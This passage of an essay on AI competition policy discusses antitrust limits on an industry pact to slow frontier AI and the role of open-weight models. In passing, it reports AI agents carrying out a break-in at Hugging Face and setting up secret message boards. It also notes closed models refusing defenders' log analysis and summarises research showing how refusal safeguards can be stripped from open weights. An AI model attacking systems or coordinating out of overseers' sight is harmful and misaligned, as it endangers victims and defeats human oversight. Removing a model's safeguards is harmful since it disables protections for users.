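Lina Khan, who ran the FTC before Ferguson, compares the White House Accord to the promises social media companies made a decade ago to police themselves. She said it would be "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and called on Congress to legislate as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. The Accord doesn't limit the pace of development, but her complaint would apply more strongly to a pact that did, because a handful of executives would decide how soon everyone else gets better AI and nobody outside could appeal.

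Supporters of a pact can reply that nobody voted for the race either. Each company already decides by itself how fast to go, and the people affected have no say. But a customer who dislikes one company's choice can switch to another, and a pact would take that option away.

Courts can intervene under present law, as the subscribers' lawsuit against four of the companies shows, but they would lose that power if Congress granted a broad exemption. The claim that no court could intervene is therefore a better argument against exempting a pact than against the pact itself.

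### How safety talks can spread

Competitors who meet for a good reason sometimes agree on other things. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of promising not to recruit some of one another's employees. Google's chief executive had sat on Apple's board while the two companies had such an arrangement. The companies settled with the government, and four later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their engineers. AI companies would have more to gain from a similar promise because, as Karpf notes, competitors are offering top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

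Technical meetings between competitors can break antitrust law even when nobody discusses prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over meetings with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. Engineers from the three companies had discussed how to build the systems, but the Commission found that the companies had also agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The case was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, and it gives European regulators a precedent for acting against a joint slowdown in AI development.

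AI companies also buy licenses to train on publishers' text and images. If four of these companies met every month to discuss safety, they could easily end up discussing how much a newspaper's archive is worth.

Still, the danger that talks will spread to other subjects is better handled with rules than with a ban. Competitors in most industries meet in trade associations without colluding. Companies can lower the risk with ordinary precautions, such as having a lawyer attend, putting the agenda in writing, and not discussing release dates, pay or prices. An outside body can collect each company's findings and pass on only the information about hazards. In the AdBlue case, the Commission told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation raised no competition concerns, including a standard filler neck for the tank.

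In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose an interim structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Companies could use such talks to warn each other quickly, but they would need an exemption to jointly promise to slow down without legal risk.

### Whether rivals expose one another

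The best evidence that rivals expose each other's failures is the warning that reportedly led to the order against Claude Fable 5. But a competitor gains from exaggerating a rival's flaws. Rivals also usually see only released models, and they did not uncover the July break-in.

Embedded evaluators could see more than any rival. But members of a pact would have a reason to keep quiet about what they learn about each other, because a scandal at one company could end the agreement or bring stricter rules for all of them. Antitrust enforcers try to counter that kind of silence by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, as Daimler did. But leniency encourages a company to reveal the agreement, which it might do without disclosing a dangerous model.

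### If the danger is as grave as the companies say

If frontier AI poses a grave danger, the loss of better products is a minor concern. Lowering the chance of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, which far outweighs any overcharge on subscriptions. The companies' talks could still spread to wages and data, but officials could manage that risk.

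The other two premises become more important if AI might kill a great many people. The people deciding how fast to build it would then have more power than most governments, which is a reason to make them accountable to someone, and it would matter more that outsiders find their mistakes. A grave danger is therefore a good argument for a limit that a government sets or supervises, but a much weaker one for a limit that the companies run themselves.

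The hard case is a government that will neither ban frontier AI development nor let companies agree to slow down. If no law is coming and a private agreement would lower the risk, officials who block it to protect subscribers are giving up far too much safety for too little benefit. But the companies would first have to show that their agreement could hold, since an agreement without penalties is weakest when members expect someone to win permanently.

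### What the threat of lawsuits costs

People who oppose vigorous enforcement worry most that it will deter companies from sharing useful information. Just Security gives the example of distillation by Chinese developers. One company might notice suspicious accounts, the networks they come from and the kinds of questions sent through them, while another sees a different part of the same campaign. If they pooled the information, both could block the campaign sooner, but company lawyers hesitate to allow this because the two are competitors.

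Some of the remedies would also restrict sales. A company can slow distillation by first releasing a model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This achieves little if a rival sells an equally good model to everyone, since the distiller can copy that one. The companies would have to coordinate their limited releases, which could look like an illegal restriction of output. They would face the same legal risk if they agreed to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary pre-release review that a recent executive order requests, but each fears losing customers if it waits alone.

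The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about warnings and shared tests, but the lawyers' caution is easiest to understand for coordinated release.

Courts are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and the judge did not rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024. A six-month pause in AI development would end long before a ruling. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, but would then have to guess, with little evidence, whether ending the pause might cause a disaster. Meanwhile, users would continue to bear any harm from the pact, and the companies would not know how much they owed.

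### Damages for a delay that prevents harm

A successful lawsuit could punish companies for doing something useful. Suppose the 90-day wait described earlier, which could cost subscribers $50 million and the companies $150 million in damages, also lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The accident would do $200 billion of damage to other people. The expected benefit is

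0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million,

or four times the subscribers' loss. The companies would get no credit for it, since the people who benefited are not in the case.

Triple damages make sense for secret cartels. If victims catch a cartel one time in three, tripling the damages makes its expected payment equal to the harm. Companies that announce an agreement on their websites are almost certain to be caught, so making them pay the actual loss would deter them well enough. Congress already limits damages to the actual loss for research ventures that notify the government, and it could do the same for a publicly announced safety delay.

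The companies' large budgets somewhat weaken the complaint about punishing prudence. A company that spends $40 billion a year on compute and sincerely expects a catastrophe could pay its share of $150 million and consider the money well spent. Executives might worry more about prison, since the Sherman Act allows sentences of up to ten years, but prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for plain price-fixing, bid-rigging and market division.

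### What the agencies have said

Neither the Justice Department nor the FTC has issued a formal position on whether the companies may agree to slow down. The public record consists mainly of remarks at events. In September, Ferguson objected to an exemption, but he was giving only a personal opinion and noted that the president would set AI policy, Godoy reports. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* describes a top American official as more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Europe's chief enforcer said at about the same time that competition reduces AI's risks.

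The administration clearly signaled its view of the exemption with its "moat-digging" remark in October, which Law360 reported, but companies cannot tell from the remark whether officials would sue over a 60-day wait or ignore it.

Political appointees will probably decide whether the Justice Department acts against a pact to slow down AI development. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took direct control of the department's Antitrust Division in late June without any formal announcement. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that in September he defended appointees' role in enforcement, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. Since President Trump opposes a slowdown, his appointees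 have a reason to act against a pact that has nothing to do with subscribers. A later president who favored a slowdown could tell the department to leave the pact alone.

The FTC has been more active on safety than on coordination. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on September 30 that the agency was investigating the whole industry for dangers to consumers. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency plans to make executives testify.

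*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR. Officials could learn whether METR is as independent as it says, but they could also scare other evaluators out of doing this work. Khan advises taking the whole investigation "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that only the president decides what the FTC does.

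This kind of case could do part of what people expect rivals to do. If a company misled the public about its safeguards, the FTC could punish it without interfering with companies' cooperation on safety. But consumer protection law doesn't target agreements between companies, so an honest, fully public agreement to slow down could pass such an investigation.

### Suing to stop a pact

The government can ask a court for an injunction without seeking damages, which avoids most of the unfairness of punishing companies for a useful delay. An injunction could forbid the companies from agreeing on the pace of development while still letting them warn one another about dangerous behavior. The carmakers' 1969 settlement made a similar distinction by restricting what the companies could exchange and say jointly.

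No injunction could force the companies to race. Each could still slow down alone, and after a public lawsuit each would know that the others wanted to. Enforcement is therefore better at preventing a coordinated slowdown than at guaranteeing fast progress. It also does nothing about one company that gets far ahead by itself.

### Published guidance

Issuing guidance would take the least government effort. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked unnamed antitrust experts whether a joint slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert preferred guidance because officials can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can correct a law. Another suggested prompt replies to companies that ask about a particular plan, and a third wished for more confidence in today's agencies.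 The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and gave no tally. Still, almost none of them wanted Congress to write an exemption, which is surprising given the Chamber's many corporate members.

The agencies could cover AI in new guidelines on competitor collaboration. They withdrew the old guidelines in 2024 and have asked for public comments on replacing them. Just Security lists RAND, the Mercatus Center and the Competitive Enterprise Institute among the organizations that asked them to cover AI. The agencies had published nothing on the subject as of August, and the Chamber's experts were still asking them to in mid-November.

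Useful guidance would give examples. It could say that companies may exchange technical details of an escape from a test environment and design a common test, but may not tell one another when their next models will finish training. This would reassure lawyers about the first two activities. But if the guidance also stated plainly that a joint delay is illegal, it could make matters worse for companies that want one.

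One of the Chamber's experts objected to any guidance that balanced lost competition against safety. The expert argued that antitrust officials know how to measure a price increase but have no special ability to judge a risk from AI. The expert also argued that once officials accepted safety as an excuse, other industries would ask them to accept jobs or the climate as excuses too. An expert who wanted regulation in advance therefore concluded that someone other than antitrust officials should do the balancing.

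### A supervised exemption

Congress could allow a joint slowdown under conditions that address the objections to a private one. An official would attend the meetings and could reject the terms. The companies would publish minutes, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Any developer could join on equal terms. The permission would expire, perhaps after six months, unless officials renewed it and explained why.

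The expiry date matters because antitrust exemptions tend to remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. Congress exempted much of the insurance business in 1945 and did not withdraw the exemption from health insurers until 2021. The harm a slowdown does to users grows with the square of its length, so an exemption that Congress forgot to end would do them a lot of harm.

Some senators have tried to pass an AI antitrust exemption quickly by adding it to the defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so an exemption included in it is more likely to pass than a separate bill, but members have less time to debate its conditions.

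A single state might also be able to act, as *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) points out. The Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own policies. Private companies share that protection if the state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises what they do. In 1980, the Court struck down California's wine-pricing system because it lacked that supervision. The state required wine producers to file prices that merchants then had to charge, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable.

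A state that approved a pact would also have to supervise it. Its officials would have to examine the length of each pause, hear from customers and be willing to reject a pause. This supervision would meet much of the demand for accountability, and the arrangement would bind subscribers and federal enforcers, which guidance cannot do. But voters in one state would set the pace of AI development for the whole country, and a state with several AI companies might supervise them leniently. Congress could also override the arrangement.

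### Mergers and cloud partnerships

A pact is easier to keep among companies that own parts of each other. In the earlier example of two companies, each got 6 a quarter if both paced and 4 if both raced, while a company that raced alone got 9 and left its rival with 2. Suppose one company owns a tenth of the other and counts a tenth of the other's profits as its own. Cheating now brings it 9.2, pacing 6.6 and a race 4.4. The least weight it must give the next quarter in order to keep the agreement falls from 0.60 to

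(9.2 − 6.6) / [(9.2 − 6.6) + (6.6 − 4.4)] = 0.54.

An AI company that owns a stake in a rival has less reason to cheat on an agreement to slow down, because it bears part of the rival's losses. This helps people who want a slowdown, but it also gives antitrust enforcers a reason to look closely at which AI companies own stakes in each other.

In January 2025, the FTC's staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received substantial rights to equity or revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The AI developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Partners also exchanged confidential technical and business information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to switch clouds, leave other developers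 short of chips and engineers, and give cloud companies access to information their rivals could not get. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Google's position is the most awkward because it owns a stake in Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Google's Gemini. Regulators could require Google to keep the staff who manage that investment away from the people who plan Gemini. They could also limit its voting rights or make it sell the stake. Any of these would do more to keep the two companies independent than suing them after they had reached an agreement.

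Current merger investigations concern companies that supply AI developers or distribute their models. Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face. The worry is that Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, could gain control of an important channel for distributing AI models or tie its users to Nvidia's hardware and software. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips and clouds. Separately, the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm, which licenses the designs of widely used processors, is exploiting that position as it begins selling its own data center chips.

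European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise too, and ten civil society groups have asked them to investigate the purchase. The regulators may lack the power to block the purchase. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in sales in the European Union, and Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year in total. Nvidia has challenged the EU's earlier review of its purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold, and a ruling is due in December. If Nvidia wins, European officials will find it harder to examine purchases of small companies that are very important to AI.

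None of these inquiries, as reported, is about an agreement to slow down.

### Separating clouds from models

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, American law professors, offer a broader program in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as a stack of four layers: chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, models and applications. A company that dominates one layer can use that position to gain power in the next. Their remedies come largely from the law of railroads, telephones and electricity. Congress could forbid companies to own businesses in neighboring layers, require those that control a bottleneck to serve all customers on equal terms, and pay for public computing as an alternative. These rules would apply before any court found a violation, which can take years.

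In a passage Bologa quotes, Gail Slater, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, worries about the problem that separation would solve: a dominant cloud company favoring its own AI through pricing, preferential access to compute, bundling or technical integration.

Requiring a cloud company to offer every AI developer equal terms would not always stop it from driving out rivals to its own AI division. Suppose a batch of AI answers sells for $10, the computing costs the cloud company $4 to provide, and the developer has $3 of other costs. If the cloud company charges every developer $8 for the computing, an independent developer loses $1 on each batch. The cloud company's AI division also loses $1 on paper, but its cloud division makes $4, so the company as a whole makes $3 while driving out its rival. A cloud company without an AI division would have no reason to do this,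 because it would lose a customer and gain nothing.

Separation would be a serious loss for a company like Google, which designs its chips and models together. It could also make AI more expensive if integrated companies are more efficient. But unlike breaking up the developers, it would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged.

Breaking up the leading developer would add a competitor, possibly of the most dangerous kind, an equally capable one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the teams' enmity. If the government split the leader into two equal companies, that lead would be zero, and neither company would take any precautions. In reality, each company would have less compute than the original, and the race has more than one prize, so the result is too bleak to take literally.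 It is still a good reason to make breakups a last resort.

### Guaranteed access to compute

Ferguson thinks the main threat to competition comes from existing monopolies in chips, energy and construction, which could squeeze AI developers. A right to buy compute on fair terms would address that threat directly. The rule would need to limit prices, as the $8 example shows, and set out how to share chips when there are too few. Without a rule for sharing chips, a cloud company could offer everyone the same contract but make them wait two years for access.

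A duty on cloud companies to rent out their spare chips might also have to cover the AI companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI come to control most of the world's usable compute, as Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel expect, cloud companies will have no chips to spare and the duty will do little. Congress would then have to make the leading developers give up capacity they had paid for, and the developers would demand compensation.

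Giving newcomers cheap compute would strengthen competition but also speed up the race. The government could reduce that conflict by reserving some of the capacity for alignment research and outside evaluation. University researchers studying alignment need to run strong models and experiment on them, and outside evaluators need chips to repeat a company's tests instead of trusting its results. Neither group would be training a new frontier model, and both could find failures that the developers had missed or kept to themselves.

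## Open-weight models as a check on concentration and secrecy

Outside researchers need strong models to study and chips to run them on. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them without asking permission, including researchers, customers and competitors. Supporters of open weights see this as a way to limit the power of the leading companies without suing them or breaking them up.

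### What outsiders get, and what they don't

People who have a model's weights can run it themselves or pay any cloud company to run it. They can also retrain it for a particular job or change what it refuses to do, so if twenty companies resell an open-weight model, each can decide what the model will refuse. They can inspect it by recording its internal activity and altering parts of it to see what happens. The developer cannot recall or quietly change their copy.

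Most of what went into the model stays with the developer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of 16 notable open releases provides the detailed account of training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires. Without that account, outsiders cannot rebuild the model or check whether someone tampered with the data. They also don't get the developer's failed experiments, its chips or its next model. Some licenses forbid commercial use or otherwise restrict use, although a developer may have trouble enforcing them against people it cannot see.

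Running a large model also takes expensive equipment. Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte each, the weights take up 1.1 terabytes of memory, which requires six data center chips with 192 gigabytes apiece. A hospital could afford to buy these chips, but most people will rent them.

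### The July letter

The companies that defended open weights in July set out their case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which began with 25 signers and grew to 235. The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

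The signers argue that start-ups and universities can build on published weights without paying to train their own models. They expect this to increase competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application builders as well as model developers. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signers also say that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that a wide community of researchers will find and fix more flaws than one company can. They concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want the government to support more compute for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

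Most of the signers, not only those that sell chips or computing, would earn more if open models did well. Mistral and Black Forest Labs already publish weights, Hugging Face distributes them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would like cheaper AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Google and OpenAI fit this pattern less well, since they sell mostly closed models but still signed within days. However, signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

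Anthropic did not sign. The investor Bill Gurley said that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Anthropic also has a grievance, because the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build the open-weight Kimi K3.

Dario Amodei's reply for Anthropic was milder than the surrounding debate. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The company with the most to lose therefore accepts much of the letter's economic case, which makes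 that part more credible. The safety claims still need evidence, and the signers cite no study for them.

### How far behind the open models are

All the benefits depend on how good open models are. Epoch AI used its index of many tests to measure how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best closed ones on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

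The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. If the frontier advances by 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so the stricter estimate is probably closer to what a customer would notice.

In newer figures, the lag depends heavily on the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and measures lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. A published model does not improve, so the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

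Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on tests their developers could not practice on. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 tests and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

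Ergo's results are uneven in the same way. The scores in the table come from Amazon (2026), which ran most of the tests itself and wrote two of them.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public programming test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
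| Amazon's private, very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, a public science test | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Open models have caught up with closed ones on the public programming test, but they are far behind on very long tasks, which matter most for automating AI research. Customers who want a working web page already have plenty of alternatives to the leading companies, but fewer alternatives could compete with those companies to reach recursive self-improvement first.

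### Lower prices

Only a closed model's developer and its partners can sell access to it, while anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) give the example of GPT-5, which customers could buy from OpenAI or Microsoft, and DeepSeek-V3, which they could buy from 16 companies. With that many sellers, the price should fall close to the cost of computing.

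Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send work to hundreds of models and switch between them easily. It handled just under 1% of the market. From May to September 2025, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Yet they processed only 21% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and earned 4% of the revenue.

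Many customers even chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. Nagle and Yue calculated that moving all of those customers to open models would have cut average prices by over 70%. Across the whole market, they estimated savings of about $25 billion in 2025, or $20 billion to $48 billion under other assumptions. They also estimated that existing users of open models would have lost $350 million to $1.23 billion by switching to closed ones. By this measure, customers were getting at most about a twentieth of the possible savings.

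The $25 billion estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out the cost of switching and anything the tests don't measure, such as reliability. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, as Eastwood mentions in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* But the low usage he found is unfavorable to open models, and OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to try them.

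Ergo gives a reason for paying more. It costs $1.41 per task on Amazon's private software test, and The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts that at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which would make Opus about $14. Ergo fails 34.6% of the tasks and Opus fails 14.7%. If a failure costs the customer *F* dollars to put right, the two cost the same when

1.41 + 0.346*F* = 14.10 + 0.147*F*,

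which gives *F* ≈ $64. An engineer can easily spend that much time on one bad piece of code. For work where mistakes are cheap, such as sorting customer emails, Ergo is the better buy.

Competition from open models did not visibly lower the prices of closed models in 2025. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models stayed roughly fixed over the five months they studied. Customers saved money by switching to open models, but few of them switched.

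Many more customers have left closed models since. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models now do 69.1% of the work on OpenRouter. If they still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, their share of revenue would be around 26%, up from 4%. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than a bank that has built its systems around Claude, so these shares exaggerate the change in the wider market. Still, a closed developer that raised its prices today would risk losing far more business than it would have in 2025.

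### New firms and Chinese models

Much of the new business goes to companies that run open models for others. One of them, Fireworks, did not have to train a frontier model to enter the market. It processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. That is twice the daily volume OpenAI sold to software developers at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume has probably grown since.

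Other new firms adapt open models or build products on them. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that companies worried about their bills were moving to cheaper open models. Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Amazon has a commercial interest in this shift because it rents out the computers that run many of these models, but the OpenRouter figures support his claim.

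Many of the open-weight models American companies adopt are Chinese. In November 2026, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. A company that has built its product on Moonshot's Kimi can keep its current copy indefinitely, but it depends on Moonshot for new versions, much as Claude's customers depend on Anthropic.

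Open weights have brought many new sellers of AI into the market, but there is much less evidence that they have brought in new frontier developers. A company that wants to train its own frontier model can learn from an open one, but it still needs the chips and the money.

### Outside safety research

Researchers can learn things from a model's weights that they could not learn by asking a closed model questions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found one pattern that controlled whether it refused. Removing the pattern made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This method requires access to the weights, and anyone who has them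 can use it to remove a model's safeguards.

Open weights also let people test a model without its developer's knowledge. If a hidden loyalty appears in one conversation in a million, testers need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 2,000 tokens per conversation and 23 cents per million tokens, the average 2025 price that Eastwood quotes for open models, the test would cost about $1,400. The same test on a closed model would cost about $11,000, which a university could also afford, but the developer could notice the testing and block it. With either model, testers would have to recognize the loyalty, and they would miss one that appeared only after a secret password.

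Open models can also help researchers study failures at the leading companies after some delay. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model were among those that took part in the July break-in. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which on Raschka's index matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from September. Outsiders could therefore run large groups of roughly comparable agents and watch whether they set up secret message boards, without an invitation from OpenAI. They would learn about agents in general, though a differently trained model might not behave as OpenAI's did.

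Research on open models thus supplements the work of embedded evaluators, who see the models that matter most but need the company's permission. Outside researchers can study open models without permission, though these models are several months behind.

### A fallback when access stops

The best example of open weights as a fallback comes from Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events left by the attacking agents. Staff first asked closed models to analyze the log, which meant sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

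Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. Its staff reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models and it signed the July letter, but its account is specific, and the company said it was not arguing against safeguards on closed models. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance for a less restricted model. Anthropic already gives selected organizations early access to its hacking models to find and fix flaws. But a company that has not been approved before an attack cannot wait for approval during one. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

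Governments can also cut off access to a model, but they can't switch off copies that customers have already downloaded. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June, customers who relied on it had to find a replacement immediately. The Next Web reports that Z.ai launched GLM 5.2 the next day, citing the order as evidence that American models were unreliable, and that its shares rose 33%.

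A Chinese model is unreliable protection against the US government, though. In July, officials were considering a ban on such models, which would require a law-abiding company to stop using one even if it still ran perfectly. Ergo is safer in that respect, but it is another three months behind.

### Chips and the decision to publish

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that openness alone does little to reduce a few companies' control over AI. Those companies still own the computing power and much of the data, and they often control the software others use to build models. Their argument fits the July letter well. A customer who leaves Anthropic for an open model will probably run it on chips from Nvidia in a data center owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which signed the letter.

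This is still an improvement for the customer, who can move an open model from one cloud to another. But that freedom is worth less if other clouds have no spare capacity. If Anthropic and OpenAI come to control most of the world's usable compute, the companies that run open models will have to bid against them for the rest. Doubling the cost of computing would raise the average open price from 23 cents to about 46 cents, still far below the $1.86 that Eastwood gives for closed models. A shortage would do more harm than the higher price, because it could leave customers unable to get chips at all.

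Developers can also stop publishing their models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) modeled how developers choose how open to be and how other companies choose which models to build on. Fitting their model to Hugging Face data, they estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore have long-term reasons to publish, such as attracting users they hope to charge later, and those reasons can change. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a paid service. In October, Meta would not say whether it would publish Muse Wonder.

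Amazon has mixed motives as well. It has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, which has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. An open model that took many customers from Claude would cost Amazon money as an investor, even if Amazon earned some of that back by running the model.

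If all open releases stopped tomorrow, people would keep the models they have. But a gap of 8 points between open and closed models today would grow to 22 in a year if closed models kept gaining 14 points a year. The old models would still be useful for reading documents or analyzing logs, but they would put much less pressure on the leading companies to keep their prices down.

### Dependence on the closed models

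Some open developers compete with the leaders by copying their models. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and brings them within a few months of the American frontier. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are right, open models are "largely hitchhiking" on closed developers' spending. Such models hold down the leaders' prices but are not an independent source of progress.

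Copying closed models may also be getting harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* explains that a follower could once train on a closed model's complete answers. For coding agents, the most valuable training resources are now the simulated work environments where a model practices by trial and error, and developers can easily hide those.

People also can't learn much about the leading companies' private models from open ones. Open models were 8 points behind the public frontier in early 2026, and Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones later in the year. The two figures use different versions of the index, but together they suggest a gap of around 13 points, or 11 months of progress at 14 points a year. Even a perfect copy of Kimi would not show anyone how Anthropic uses its private models or whether those models obey.

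An open model shows the minimum that the leading companies' models can probably do. If researchers find that GLM 5.3 can build working attacks on a web browser, they can be fairly sure that OpenAI and Anthropic had models with that ability months earlier, whatever the companies have said. A government without access to either company could learn this for a few thousand dollars.

### If the leaders slow down and stop publishing

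Suppose the leading companies agree to slow down and also stop releasing new models and research. They keep selling their existing models and improve their private ones by 7 points a year instead of 14. Open-weight developers don't join. At the start, the best open model is 8 points behind the best public closed model and 13 points behind the best private one.

Open developers can keep copying the closed models already on sale, so we assume their models improve by 14 points a year until they catch up, which takes about seven months. After that, the developers have nothing better to copy and must rely on their own research. The table shows how far ahead of open models the best private model would be.

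| Share of open models' progress that comes from copying | Private lead at the start | After seven months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 points | 9 points | None; open models are 1 point ahead |
| Half | 13 points | 9 points | 9 points |
| All | 13 points | 9 points | 19 points |

Customers are fairly well protected in every row. After seven months, they can get an open model as good as anything the leading companies sell, probably for much less. The companies then have to release something better or lose business, so an agreement to withhold models from the public would be hard to keep for long. The agreement would be easier to keep if the companies earned most of their money by using AI themselves, because they would care less about losing customers.

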